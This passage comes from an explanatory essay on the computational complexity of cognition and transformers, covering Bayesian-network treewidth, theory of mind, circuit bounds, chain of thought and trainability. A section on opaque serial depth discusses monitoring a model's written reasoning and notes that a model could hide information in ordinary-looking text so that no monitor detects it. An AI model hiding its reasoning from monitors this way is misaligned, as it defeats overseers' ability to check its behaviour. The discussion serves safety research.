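For Bayesian inference, F takes a Bayesian network and some observations and returns the probability of a variable. The previous section's translation of logical formulas into networks covers step 2. It also rules out the number of parents per variable as a candidate for step 3, because no variable in those networks needs more than three parents or two values.

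Treewidth is the parameter that works. It measures how far a network is from being a tree, and it is defined on the graph made by joining every pair of variables that share a child and replacing all the arrows with plain lines. This graph is covered with overlapping groups of variables, called bags, which are arranged in a tree. Every line must lie inside some bag, and the bags containing any given variable must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. A tree of plain lines has treewidth 1, a ring has 2, and a square grid with s variables on each side has s.

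The junction-tree algorithm builds a table for each bag, with one row for each combination of values its variables can take. If the treewidth is w and each variable has at most c values, a table has at most c^(w+1) rows with a good arrangement of bags. The total work is then about n × c^(w+1) steps, where n is the number of variables, so it grows linearly with n when w and c are fixed.

Here is a small case, adapted from an example in Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Four dials stand in a ring, and each points to a, b or c with equal probability. A lamp hangs between each pair of neighbours and lights only for certain settings:

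| Lamp between dials | Settings that light it |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | aa, ba |
| 2 and 3 | ab, ba, bc, cb |
| 3 and 4 | ba, bb |
| 1 and 4 | aa, ab, ba, ca |

The probability that all four lamps light can be computed with two bags, one containing dials 1, 3 and 4 and the other containing dials 1, 2 and 3. Each bag's table has 27 rows, compared with 3^4 = 81 joint settings for all four dials.

In the first bag, the lamp between dials 3 and 4 forces dial 3 to b. The lamp between dials 1 and 4 then allows four rows, with those two dials at aa, ab, ba or ca. The calculation for the second bag uses only the number of these rows for each setting of dials 1 and 3, which are in both bags. Two rows have dial 1 at a, one has it at b and one has it at c, and all four have dial 3 at b. In the second bag, the other two lamps allow only aab and bab for dials 1, 2 and 3. The setting aab matches two rows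 from the first bag and bab matches one, so three of the 81 settings are allowed and the probability is 1/27.

The saving is small with four dials, but a ring of 50 needs only 48 bags of 27 rows, or 1,296 rows, compared with about 7 × 10^23 joint settings. Networks with the same number of variables can also differ in treewidth, and therefore in the size of their tables. A chain of 900 yes-or-no variables needs 899 tables of four rows each, but if the variables form a 30-by-30 grid, a single table can have 2^31 rows, about two billion.

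Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag asked in 2010 whether a better algorithm could remove the need for small treewidth. They showed how to translate puzzles like the one with the lamps into Bayesian networks while adding only a constant to the treewidth, then applied a known lower bound for such puzzles. Unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails, any algorithm for arbitrary networks therefore needs a running time whose exponent grows almost in proportion to the treewidth.

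If OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT is correct, the hypothesis is false and this theorem no longer supports any limit. A weaker conclusion would still hold, that inference is W[1]-hard in the treewidth when the number of values is unlimited. Suppose there are ten dials, each with 1,000 positions, one for each guest on the organiser's list. A lamp between each pair of dials lights if the two are set to different guests who have no conflict. All 45 lamps can light at once only if the list contains ten guests who all get along. This hardness is why the tractable set has to include both the treewidth and the number of values. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, prove a stronger hardness result with the number of variables as the parameter.

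Some networks with large treewidth are not hard. Kwisthout and colleagues say that their theorem still allows fast algorithms for networks with special structure, such as a graph that can be drawn without crossing lines. If a model succeeds on networks of large treewidth, a researcher should look for such structure before concluding that the model has done something impossible.

Finding the most probable combination of hypotheses requires one more restriction. According to Kwisthout (2015), the problem is tractable when treewidth is small, each variable has few values and the best combination has a high probability. The high probability helps because at most three combinations can each have a probability of 30% or more. If the best combination reaches 30%, a program can fix the hypotheses one at a time, drop every partial combination that falls below 30%, and never have more than three to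 extend. It still needs small treewidth to calculate those probabilities.

### Changing the wiring without changing the length

A researcher could test step 7 on a language model with 60 dials and 90 lamps. Each dial connects to three lamps and each lamp to two dials, so any wiring can be described in one sentence per lamp. In one condition, the dials form two rings of 30 joined by rungs, which gives a treewidth of at most 4. In the other, the connections are random, and the treewidth typically grows in proportion to the number of dials. The researcher tells the model which lamps are on and asks for the probability that a particular dial points to a. The dials should be named at random and the sentences shuffled, or the ring condition will be easier simply because neighbours appear close together in the text. The researcher can compute the correct answers with the junction-tree algorithm.

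If the model uses a method like the junction tree, it should do worse on the random wiring, or need a longer chain of thought to do as well. Belief propagation, another plausible method, could produce the opposite result. It repeatedly updates each dial's probabilities using messages from neighbouring dials, as if the network were a tree. This is exact on trees but can be very inaccurate on short loops, where evidence returns to the same dial and is counted twice. The ladder has many loops of four dials, while the random wiring has few short loops. If the lamps are unreliable enough that a dial's influence fades with distance, belief propagation should do better on the random wiring despite its larger treewidth.

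On a simple chain, the two methods give the same answers, and both look like exact Bayesian inference. The experiment could distinguish the two methods. A third possible result, in which the model is equally accurate on both wirings, would be evidence against the claim that treewidth limits this model at the sizes tested.

### Reasoning about other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want. Many psychologists suspect that its difficulty comes from nesting, as in "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that Ann knows". Van de Pol and colleagues tested this idea mathematically, and their result went against it.

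Their function takes a description of a situation, a sequence of events and a statement about someone's beliefs, and returns whether the statement is true after the events. The description lists the possible states of the world and, for each person, which of those states they can't tell apart. In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The description of the move contains two possibilities, that the marble stayed and that it moved without Sally noticing. The statement to check is that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

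Van de Pol and colleagues proved that this function is PSPACE-complete, then analysed seven parameters. Limiting the depth of nesting in the statement doesn't make the function tractable, because it remains NP-hard with one person and one level of belief. Suppose someone tosses 30 coins while Sally is out of the room. She has to allow for 2^30 outcomes. Deciding whether she considers it possible that the coins satisfy a given logical formula is the satisfiability problem again, even though it involves no beliefs about beliefs.

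Limiting both the number of events, u, and the number of possibilities in each, e, does make the task feasible, though limiting only one does not. The list of possible states can grow by a factor of at most e^u, which is 1,024 for ten events with two possibilities each and over a billion for thirty. Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the hardness comes from reasoning about change in general rather than anything specific to social reasoning. They add that nesting may still be difficult for people for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

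The seven parameters can be combined in 128 ways, and the 2018 analysis left 14 of them open. *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates* (Bolander and Lequen, 2022) settled these and found a second set of limits that makes the problem tractable. It restricts the number of people, basic facts and events, as well as the length of the statement and of the conditions under which events occur.

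Bolander and Lequen also partly support the original suspicion about nesting. Van de Pol and colleagues measured nesting in the final statement, but checking a simple statement can require deeper nesting when events depend on beliefs, for example if Bob leaves only when he thinks Ann knows his secret. This deeper nesting may explain the hardness, even though nesting in the final statement doesn't. Bolander and Lequen prove that the depth needed is at most o + u × c, where o is the depth of the final statement, u is the number of successive events, and c is the maximum length of an event's condition. If an algorithm may reason only to a fixed depth, and the numbers of people and facts are also small, the problem becomes FPT. They present this as an informal argument that still needs a proper definition of limited depth.

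A researcher who tests a language model's theory of mind only by adding levels of nesting to the question could therefore miss the main source of hardness. To test for it, she could keep the question at one level and replace events that Sally sees with events that Sally doesn't see, keeping the story the same length. The question would have to require the model to combine the unseen events, as the one about the coins does. Asking where Sally thinks the marble is would not be enough, because the model only has to remember where she last saw it, however much happens while she is away.

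### The FPT-Cognition thesis and its weak points

Van Rooij proposed the FPT-Cognition thesis in her dissertation to replace the stricter P-Cognition thesis. It holds that human cognitive capacities are limited to functions that are FPT for one or more parameters that are small in practice. Besold and Robere extend the same requirement to models of cognitive capacities in artificial intelligence. The thesis states a necessary condition, so proving that F is FPT shows only that a system could have the capacity. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several human abilities for which the P-Cognition thesis fails and the FPT-Cognition thesis succeeds. It also reviews a case of social reasoning whose computational complexity doesn't match the difficulty people experience.

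One weakness is that f(k) can be enormous. In Bolander and Lequen's proof, the bound on the number of possible states starts at 2^p for p basic facts, and each further level of depth turns a bound g into 2^(a × g) × g, where a is the number of people. They illustrate their framework with a puzzle about two generals who coordinate an attack by messenger. With two people and three facts, the bound is 8 at depth zero, 524,288 at depth one, and a number with more than 315,000 digits at depth two. The puzzle itself is far easier than the bound suggests, since there are only four states to consider after two messages. Besold and Robere note that most known FPT algorithms have reasonable growth functions, and they regard even exponential growth in k as acceptable if k is sure to be small.

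A researcher can avoid the problem by stating f explicitly and comparing it with the number of operations the model can perform. The large model considered earlier performs a few times 10^17 operations in a long chain of thought. At one operation per row, it could fill 100 junction-tree tables of yes-or-no variables up to a treewidth of about 50, but not 60. In practice the limit would be much lower, because a network uses many operations for each useful step.

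The thesis is also easy to satisfy after the fact. Every computable problem is FPT for some parameter, because one can choose the input length as k and let f(k) be the whole running time. A researcher with 128 sets of parameters to choose from may also find one whose parameters happen to be small wherever her model succeeded. She should name the parameters before the experiment, measure them without looking at the model's answers, and test the prediction on new inputs. Even well-motivated parameters need this check. Van de Pol and colleagues think it reasonable that people consider few events and few possibilities at once, but say that only empirical research can confirm it.

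Transformers face a further difficulty, because FPT limits the total work but not how much of it has to happen in sequence. On a chain of 1,000 variables, the junction-tree algorithm passes results from one table to the next 998 times. A parallel version can combine neighbouring tables in pairs and finish in about ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, while a network has a fixed number of layers. Even the five cups, which have only 120 possible orders and so make every sensible parameter tiny, probably can't be tracked through lists of every length in a single forward pass.

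## What a transformer of fixed depth can and cannot compute

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through a list of swaps only if enough of the work can run in parallel. Complexity theorists measure this with circuits.

### Circuits and their depth

A circuit's size is the number of gates in it, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate has its own piece of hardware, the size is the amount of hardware and the depth is the running time.

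Three classes of problems matter for transformers. All of them let the number of gates grow polynomially with the input length n.

- AC0 allows a constant depth and AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs.
- TC0 also has a constant depth, but adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each gate has at most two inputs.

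Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones, shows how these circuit classes differ. An NC1 circuit can find the parity of each pair of neighbouring bits, then combine the results in pairs, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits. A TC0 circuit can count the ones instead. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k bits are 1, for any k, and one level of gates runs this test for every k at once. The string has exactly k ones if the test succeeds for k and fails for k + 1, so a few more gates can check whether the count is odd. The depth of this circuit does not grow with the length of the string. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits, which lack majority gates, cannot compute parity.

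AC0 is therefore smaller than TC0. TC0 lies inside NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can count in logarithmic depth. NC1 in turn lies inside the class of problems that a program can solve with logarithmic memory, which lies inside P (Lin and Barcelo, 2025, *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*). Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. Even whether TC0 equals P is still an open question (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*).

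### Why a forward pass fits in TC0

Take a transformer with a fixed number of layers, and suppose it stores every number in at most c × log₂ n bits, for some constant c. Each number then has at most n^c possible values, which is polynomial in n. A TC0 circuit can imitate the transformer as follows, if its vectors have a fixed length:

1. Any function of a few such numbers has a table with polynomially many rows. A circuit can hold this table in constant depth, with an AND gate to recognise each row and OR gates to produce the output.
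2. The vector at each position starts out as a function of the token and the position, so a table supplies it.
3. The attention score between two positions depends only on their two vectors. The circuit uses one table for each of the roughly n² pairs, and another to turn each score into a weight.
4. Attention then adds up n weighted vectors. A table for n numbers would have exponentially many rows, so the circuit counts instead. It copies a binary digit worth 8 onto eight wires and a digit worth 16 onto sixteen, so that the ones on a number's wires add up to the number. No digit is worth more than n^c, so the wires stay polynomial in number. Counting the ones on all of them, as in the parity circuit, gives the sum.
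5. The remaining operations, including the feed-forward network, act on one position at a time, so tables are enough.
6. If one layer needs a circuit of depth k, then L layers need depth kL. Since L and k don't grow with n, the depth is constant.

Only the addition in step 4 needs majority gates. The bound therefore depends on how attention combines positions and how precisely it does so. Softmax attention, the kind in real language models, gives some weight to every position it can see. Theorists also study two simplified versions. Average hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score, and unique hard attention picks just one of them. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect these upper bounds:

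| Attention | Bits per number | Everything it can recognise is in |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any number | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | Constant | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 |

Precision makes no difference to unique hard attention because such a model can produce few different vectors. Each new vector combines two old ones, so Lin and Barcelo count about n possible vectors at the start, n² after one layer, and n⁴ after two. With a fixed number of layers the total stays polynomial, so a circuit simulating the model can give every vector a short label. The circuit can then find the highest score by comparing scores, without counting.

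Long sums become unreliable when each number has a constant number of bits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so a model that counts by adding ones in this format stops at 256.

### Five cups and three cups

Tracking five cups is in NC1. A circuit can replace each pair of consecutive swaps with their combined effect, which is one of 120 rearrangements, and then keep combining the results in pairs until one is left. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and each round needs only a table of 120 × 120 entries.

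In 1986 David Barrington proved that the problem is also as hard as anything in NC1. His reduction turns a circuit into a list of rearrangements of five objects. The simplest list has one entry, which rearranges the cups if a certain input bit is 1 and otherwise leaves them alone. Longer lists represent gates. Suppose list P performs the rearrangement σ if condition A holds and has no effect otherwise, and list Q does the same with τ for condition B. To represent "A and B", the reduction performs P, performs Q, undoes P and undoes Q. If only one condition holds, a rearrangement and its reverse cancel out, and the cups end where they began. If both hold, the effects need not cancel, because the order of rearrangements matters. For example:

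- σ moves the cups 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1.
- τ moves them 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1.
- Performing σ, performing τ, undoing σ and undoing τ moves them 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1.

So every cup moves if both conditions hold, and otherwise none does. When the cups move, they again follow a cycle through all five positions, so the reduction can rename the positions and use the result to build the next gate. A NOT gate takes one more rearrangement. Each level of gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth c × log₂ n gives a list of n^(2c) entries, which is polynomial in n. The translation also works for lists of swaps, because four swaps can produce a cycle through five positions, and one swap repeated four times can replace an entry that moves nothing.

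A TC0 circuit that tracked five cups would therefore solve every problem in NC1. Unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and O(log n) bits per number can track five cups through lists of every length in one forward pass. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, point out that tracking chess moves and evaluating programs are at least as hard. They also write that these tasks lie strictly outside what transformers can express, but no one has proved this. Tracking cups needs only a fixed, finite memory, and Lin and Barcelo list as open whether TC0 contains every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a machine with such a memory can recognise.

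With three cups, a circuit can find a cup's final position by counting. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2, and let swap 0 exchange positions 1 and 2, swap 1 exchange 0 and 1, and swap 2 exchange 0 and 2. Swap k then moves the cup at position x to position k − x, modulo 3. After three swaps k₁, k₂ and k₃, a cup that started at x is at k₃ − k₂ + k₁ − x. If the swaps are 1, 2 and 0, for instance, a cup that started at 0 ends at 0 − 2 + 1 − 0 = −1, which is position 2. For a list of any length, the final position is a sum with alternating signs, so the circuit only has to count how often each swap occurs at odd-numbered and even-numbered steps, which a TC0 circuit can do.

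Barrington's construction fails for three cups. Performing two rearrangements and then undoing both can only rotate three cups or return them to where they started, and doing the same with two rotations always returns them to where they started. The construction can therefore represent an AND gate, but not an AND of two ANDs. With four cups it fails one level later, and tracking four cups is also in TC0. With five cups, the construction can represent ANDs nested to any depth.

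### More layers, more positions and more steps

A transformer with enough layers is well suited to combining swaps in pairs. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, show how to build a transformer that recognises a given regular language up to any chosen input length, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of that length. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes twenty rounds. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 96 layers, which allows more than four per round. Barrington's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a large model that tracks five cups through every list that fits in its context. But unless TC0 = NC1, the longest list a model can handle in one pass should depend on its number of layers.

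Extra positions help less than extra layers. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots after the input, let a model do more work in parallel but give it no more sequential steps. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens computes exactly AC0 if its precision is constant and exactly TC0 if its precision grows with log n. They expect that without padding it can't compute everything in these classes, because attention compares only about n² pairs of positions per layer and some circuits have far more gates than that. Padding alone therefore can't solve the problem of the five cups unless TC0 = NC1.

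A transformer of fixed depth can compute more if it runs the same layers repeatedly. With padding and about log n loops, where n is the input length, the transformers studied by Svete and colleagues can solve every problem in NC1 and some that are probably outside it, such as deciding whether any route connects two points in a network. Each loop can join the known routes end to end, which doubles the length of the routes it can find, so twenty loops are enough for routes of a million steps.

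A chain of thought also adds sequential steps, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report how much it adds at each length:

| Intermediate tokens | Attention and precision | What the model can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Softmax, constant | Only problems in AC0 |
| About log n | Softmax, log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Average hard, log n | All problems solvable in linear time, none that need more than quadratic time |
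| Polynomial in n | Average hard, log n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Softmax, log n | Anything a program can recognise |

Generating a logarithmic number of tokens doesn't take the model out of TC0, because the number of possible transcripts is only polynomial. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about n^15.6 possible sequences of log₂ n tokens. A circuit can check all of these in parallel and select the one in which every token matches what the model would generate.

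With about n tokens, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so each forward pass only has to apply one swap to the latest order. With polynomially many tokens, it can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, looks for the last time the machine was in the same place, and reads what it wrote there. Brösamle and Eckstein also analyse models that periodically replace the tokens they have written with a summary. These models can run the same computations, and the context they need depends on how much memory the computation uses rather than its running time.

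Recurrent networks read one token at a time, so they take n sequential steps on an input of n tokens without writing anything. An ordinary recurrent network can keep the order of five cups in its memory and update it after each swap. Training is slow, though, because the network can't process a token until it has finished the one before. State-space models and other linear recurrent networks avoid this delay by using a simpler update, which multiplies the old memory by a matrix A and adds a term for the new token. Mishra and colleagues explain that such a model is no better than a transformer at tracking five cups if A is the same for every token or only rescales each entry of the memory. Rescaling isn't enough because it gives the same result in any order, while the result of swapping cups depends on the order of the swaps. A linear network can track the cups if A depends on the token and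 can move entries around.

### How much the idealisations matter

Real models use softmax attention, 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and a fixed maximum input length. One could object that these theorems describe their assumptions more than they describe transformers, since the results in the tables change with the assumed attention and precision.

The objection is weak against the upper bounds, which a researcher needs to rule out an explanation. Svete and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even if the length of its vectors and the number of bits per number are both polynomial in n. This holds for softmax and average hard attention, with or without padding. So pointing out that a real model is more precise than the theory assumed does not defend the claim that a fixed number of layers tracks five cups at every length.

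Theorists also have to decide how far the weights may vary with the input length. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) warn that without a limit, a construction could decide undecidable problems, as a family of circuits can if the right circuit is supplied for each length. They suggest requiring that a fast program can generate the weights and position encodings for each length. This restriction changes little for tracking five cups, because even a transformer with separate weights for each length could track them only if TC0 and NC1 are equal when both allow a separate circuit for each length. Theorists doubt that too.

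Results about what transformers can do are more sensitive to apparently minor assumptions. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) analyse models with a fixed number format and no information about token positions. Such a model can recognise only properties that depend on how often each token occurs in the input, up to some maximum count. It can check that an input contains exactly five a's, but not that it contains more a's than b's, even if it generates more tokens. Language models do get information about position, so this result doesn't apply to them directly.

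Brösamle and Eckstein found a similar problem in the usual proofs that a chain of thought can imitate a Turing machine. Those proofs rely on numbers that become more precise as the input grows, and rounding can break the constructions on short inputs, even at 32 bits. Their own construction uses softmax attention and rounded numbers, and its depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of entries in each vector) grow with the logarithm of the context length. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. To test which theory better predicts real training, they trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles. Larger models handled longer contexts better, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This result comes from a single task, but it supports treating depth and width as the resources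 that need to grow.

In the five cups example, the idealisation that matters most is that the input can be arbitrarily long. A real model has a maximum input length, so a researcher needs a bound stated for specific sizes to rule out an explanation of that model.

### A bound for a layer of known size

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou gave such a bound in 2024 for one attention layer. Their task is function composition, which means looking something up in one list and then looking up the result in another. Suppose a prompt lists each person's boss and home city, for n people and n possible cities. It ends with a question about where Ann's boss lives, and the last token is "Ann".

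The layer has H attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation. Each head adds up vectors of d numbers, and the layer stores each number in p bits. At the last token, each head computes a weighted average over the prompt. The list of cities contributes only the weighted sum of its vectors, which is d numbers, and the sum of its weights, which is one number. The last position therefore receives at most H(d + 1)p bits from the list of cities.

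The head hasn't yet found out who Ann's boss is when it computes the weights. The same bits must therefore give the right answer whoever the boss turns out to be, so they have to determine all n cities. There are n^n possible lists of cities, and distinguishing them takes n log₂ n bits. The layer must fail for some prompts if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

In that case, two different lists of cities produce the same bits. The lists differ in the city they give for at least one person. If that person is Ann's boss, the layer gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong about one of them. This argument doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

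A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, each with vectors of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, H(d + 1)p is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, and n log₂ n exceeds this once n reaches about 14,350. One such layer therefore can't answer the question correctly for every list of that many people or more. GPT-3's context held only 2,048 tokens, too few for such a list, but a list of 14,350 people would fit into a context of one million tokens.

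A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first layer can find Ann's boss and the second can look up the boss's city. Chen, Peng and Wu extended the result to chains of L lookups, for transformers in which each position sees only the positions before it, as in language models. They proved that, for any fixed L, the total width Hdp of a model with L layers must grow as a power of the prompt length, while a model with one more layer can do the task with exponentially less. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture either, but the exponent shrinks as L increases, and for 96 layers the theorem gives no useful lower bound. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that proving such limits for transformers in which every position sees the whole input would be a breakthrough, because it would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits.

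### Work that has to pass through text

A transformer of fixed depth can carry out a very long sequence of dependent steps only by writing tokens and reading them back. AI safety researchers have concluded from this that if a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass provides, some of the model's reasoning has to appear in its chain of thought, where people or other programs can monitor it.

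In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measurement. They treat everything a system computes while producing an answer as one large circuit and mark the points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. For each marked point, they consider the shallowest circuit that could compute it from the other marked points, using a number of gates polynomial in the number of weights. The system's opaque serial depth is the greatest depth among these circuits. The limit on gates excludes giant lookup tables, which would make almost any function look shallow.

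Finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds by constructing a circuit and measuring its depth. Each gate applies a function to one number or combines two, so adding 1,024 numbers takes a depth of ten. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. An upper bound is enough for the safety argument because it limits how long a chain of hidden steps can be.

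Much depends on which points count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that developers can apply before training begins. A token counts if the model's initial training on human-readable material gave it its meaning, if the developers have not added new kinds of output, and if they have not altered the model to treat its tokens as a different type of data. With this rule, the depth of a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of D numbers and an input of S tokens is roughly

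L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For GPT-3, with D = 12,288 and S = 2,048, this comes to 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. An input of a million tokens would raise it by only 11%. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source model with a chain of thought exceeds 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model exceeded twice that.

Other designs could be much deeper. Some experimental models feed their internal vectors back into themselves instead of writing tokens, which multiplies the depth by the number of steps. A model with GPT-3's dimensions that took 1,000 of these steps would have a depth of about eight million. Looping the layers multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may have looped layers. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of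 the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The measurement can also depend heavily on a judgement about what people can interpret. DiffusionGemma writes by revising many tokens in parallel over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts DiffusionGemma's upper bound at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate states between these steps count as uninterpretable, and at 1.1 times if they count as interpretable.

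To conclude that a model must write down its reasoning on a task, one also needs to know that every feasible circuit for the task is deep. Theorists can seldom prove this, and a circuit of depth 8,000 can do a lot. Twenty rounds of table lookups would track five cups through a million swaps, so GPT-3 would have ample depth to do it without writing anything down. A task more likely to require written reasoning is applying a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, 1,000 times in a row. The widely used SHA-256 has 64 rounds, so this takes 64,000 rounds one after another. Nobody has found a shortcut or proved that none exists.

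Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, readers may not be able to follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a transformer could in principle hide information in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor would detect it. Training can also garble a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues' proposed measure deliberately ignores this, because nobody can tell before training whether it will happen.

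## What training can and cannot find

Proofs about circuits concern what a transformer could compute with the right weights. In practice, the weights come from training, which starts with random values and adjusts them by gradient descent. A researcher who argues that her model computes a function because transformers can express it still has to ask whether training would find weights that compute it.

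### Parity and sensitivity

Parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of ones, is the best-studied function that transformers can express but learn poorly. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity, but they could not find such weights by training. Transformers trained on short strings also fail on longer ones, while older recurrent networks learn parity easily and at any length.

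Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function on a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if someone flipped them one at a time. Averaging over all strings of the same length gives the average sensitivity:

| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
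| Parity | 101 |
| Majority (are most bits ones?) | about 8 |
| First bit | 1 |

Attention computes weighted averages, which makes high sensitivity hard to achieve. Flipping one bit in a string of 1,000 changes the fraction of ones by only 0.001, but it reverses the parity. Very large weights can magnify such a small difference. So can layer normalisation, a standard operation that divides each vector by the spread of its entries, which makes small differences large when the entries are nearly equal.

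Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer needs at least one of the two. If s is the average sensitivity at length n, B is the total magnification by layer normalisation, H is the number of attention heads, and C is a quantity that grows with the size of the weights, then

C × (average of B²) ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n.

For parity, s equals n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n. It does not grow for majority or the first bit.

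This kind of magnification is fragile because it requires a vector's entries to be almost equal, and a small random change to the weights makes them less equal. Hahn and Rofin show that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, any random change to its weights, however small, causes large errors on long enough strings. With answers coded as +1 and −1, the average squared error is at least about 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs 0.

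Researchers often picture training as a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the error. The weights that compute parity on long strings lie at the bottom of a very narrow hole, and the slopes around it do little to guide gradient descent toward it. The narrowness also explains why models fail on longer strings. Training usually stops near the exact solution, and a deviation too small to cause errors at 20 bits can cause them at 200.

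To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer. Solutions for majority, the first bit and the average of the bits were orders of magnitude less fragile, and their fragility hardly rose with length. Some runs on 25-bit parity succeeded, so training can find parity at this length. In those runs, the error fell suddenly just as fragility rose sharply. The theorem describes the shape of the landscape in the limit of very long strings, so it does not establish the length at which training will fail.

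The same bias affects what a model does on inputs not covered by its training data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled by a random function. On the remaining strings, the transformers behaved like a less sensitive function than the true one. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found that low sensitivity also goes with flatter solutions when the inputs are not bits. If two functions fit a model's test results equally well, a researcher therefore has some reason to think the model computes the less sensitive one.

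A chain of thought removes the difficulty. If the model writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new token depends only on the previous one and the next input bit. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, fragility stayed low with this method even at around 300 bits. Extra sequential depth can't explain the improvement, because parity doesn't need it.

### Which algorithms extend to longer inputs

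Sensitivity does not explain every failure. One example is the task of deciding whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. In a random string only the last few letters matter, so the average sensitivity is low. Transformers still have difficulty doing this perfectly on strings longer than those in their training data, although recurrent networks do it easily.

Length generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. More data and larger models often don't produce it. Nogueira and colleagues found in 2021 that models with 50 million to 3 billion weights could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, that transformers generalise to longer inputs on the tasks that a simple RASP-L program solves. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations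 resemble a transformer's, with strict limits on how a program may use token positions. Zhou and colleagues did not define the language completely, so nobody could prove that a task had no simple RASP-L program.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced it with a precisely defined language, C-RASP. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare the results. It can then use these comparisons as conditions for further counts. To check that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep, for example, a program tests three things:

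1. At the current position, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4.
2. The same has been true at every earlier position.
3. At the end of the string, the two numbers are equal.

Huang and colleagues also let C-RASP programs use limited information about position, such as which letter came just before or whether a position is odd or even, but even then no program computes parity. A comparison can test whether a count has passed a threshold, but parity changes with every additional 1. This also rules out tracking cups. If a list of moves may include "do nothing", then following just two cups is the parity problem, since their final positions depend only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A fixed-depth transformer can express tracking two, three or four cups, but no C-RASP program can.

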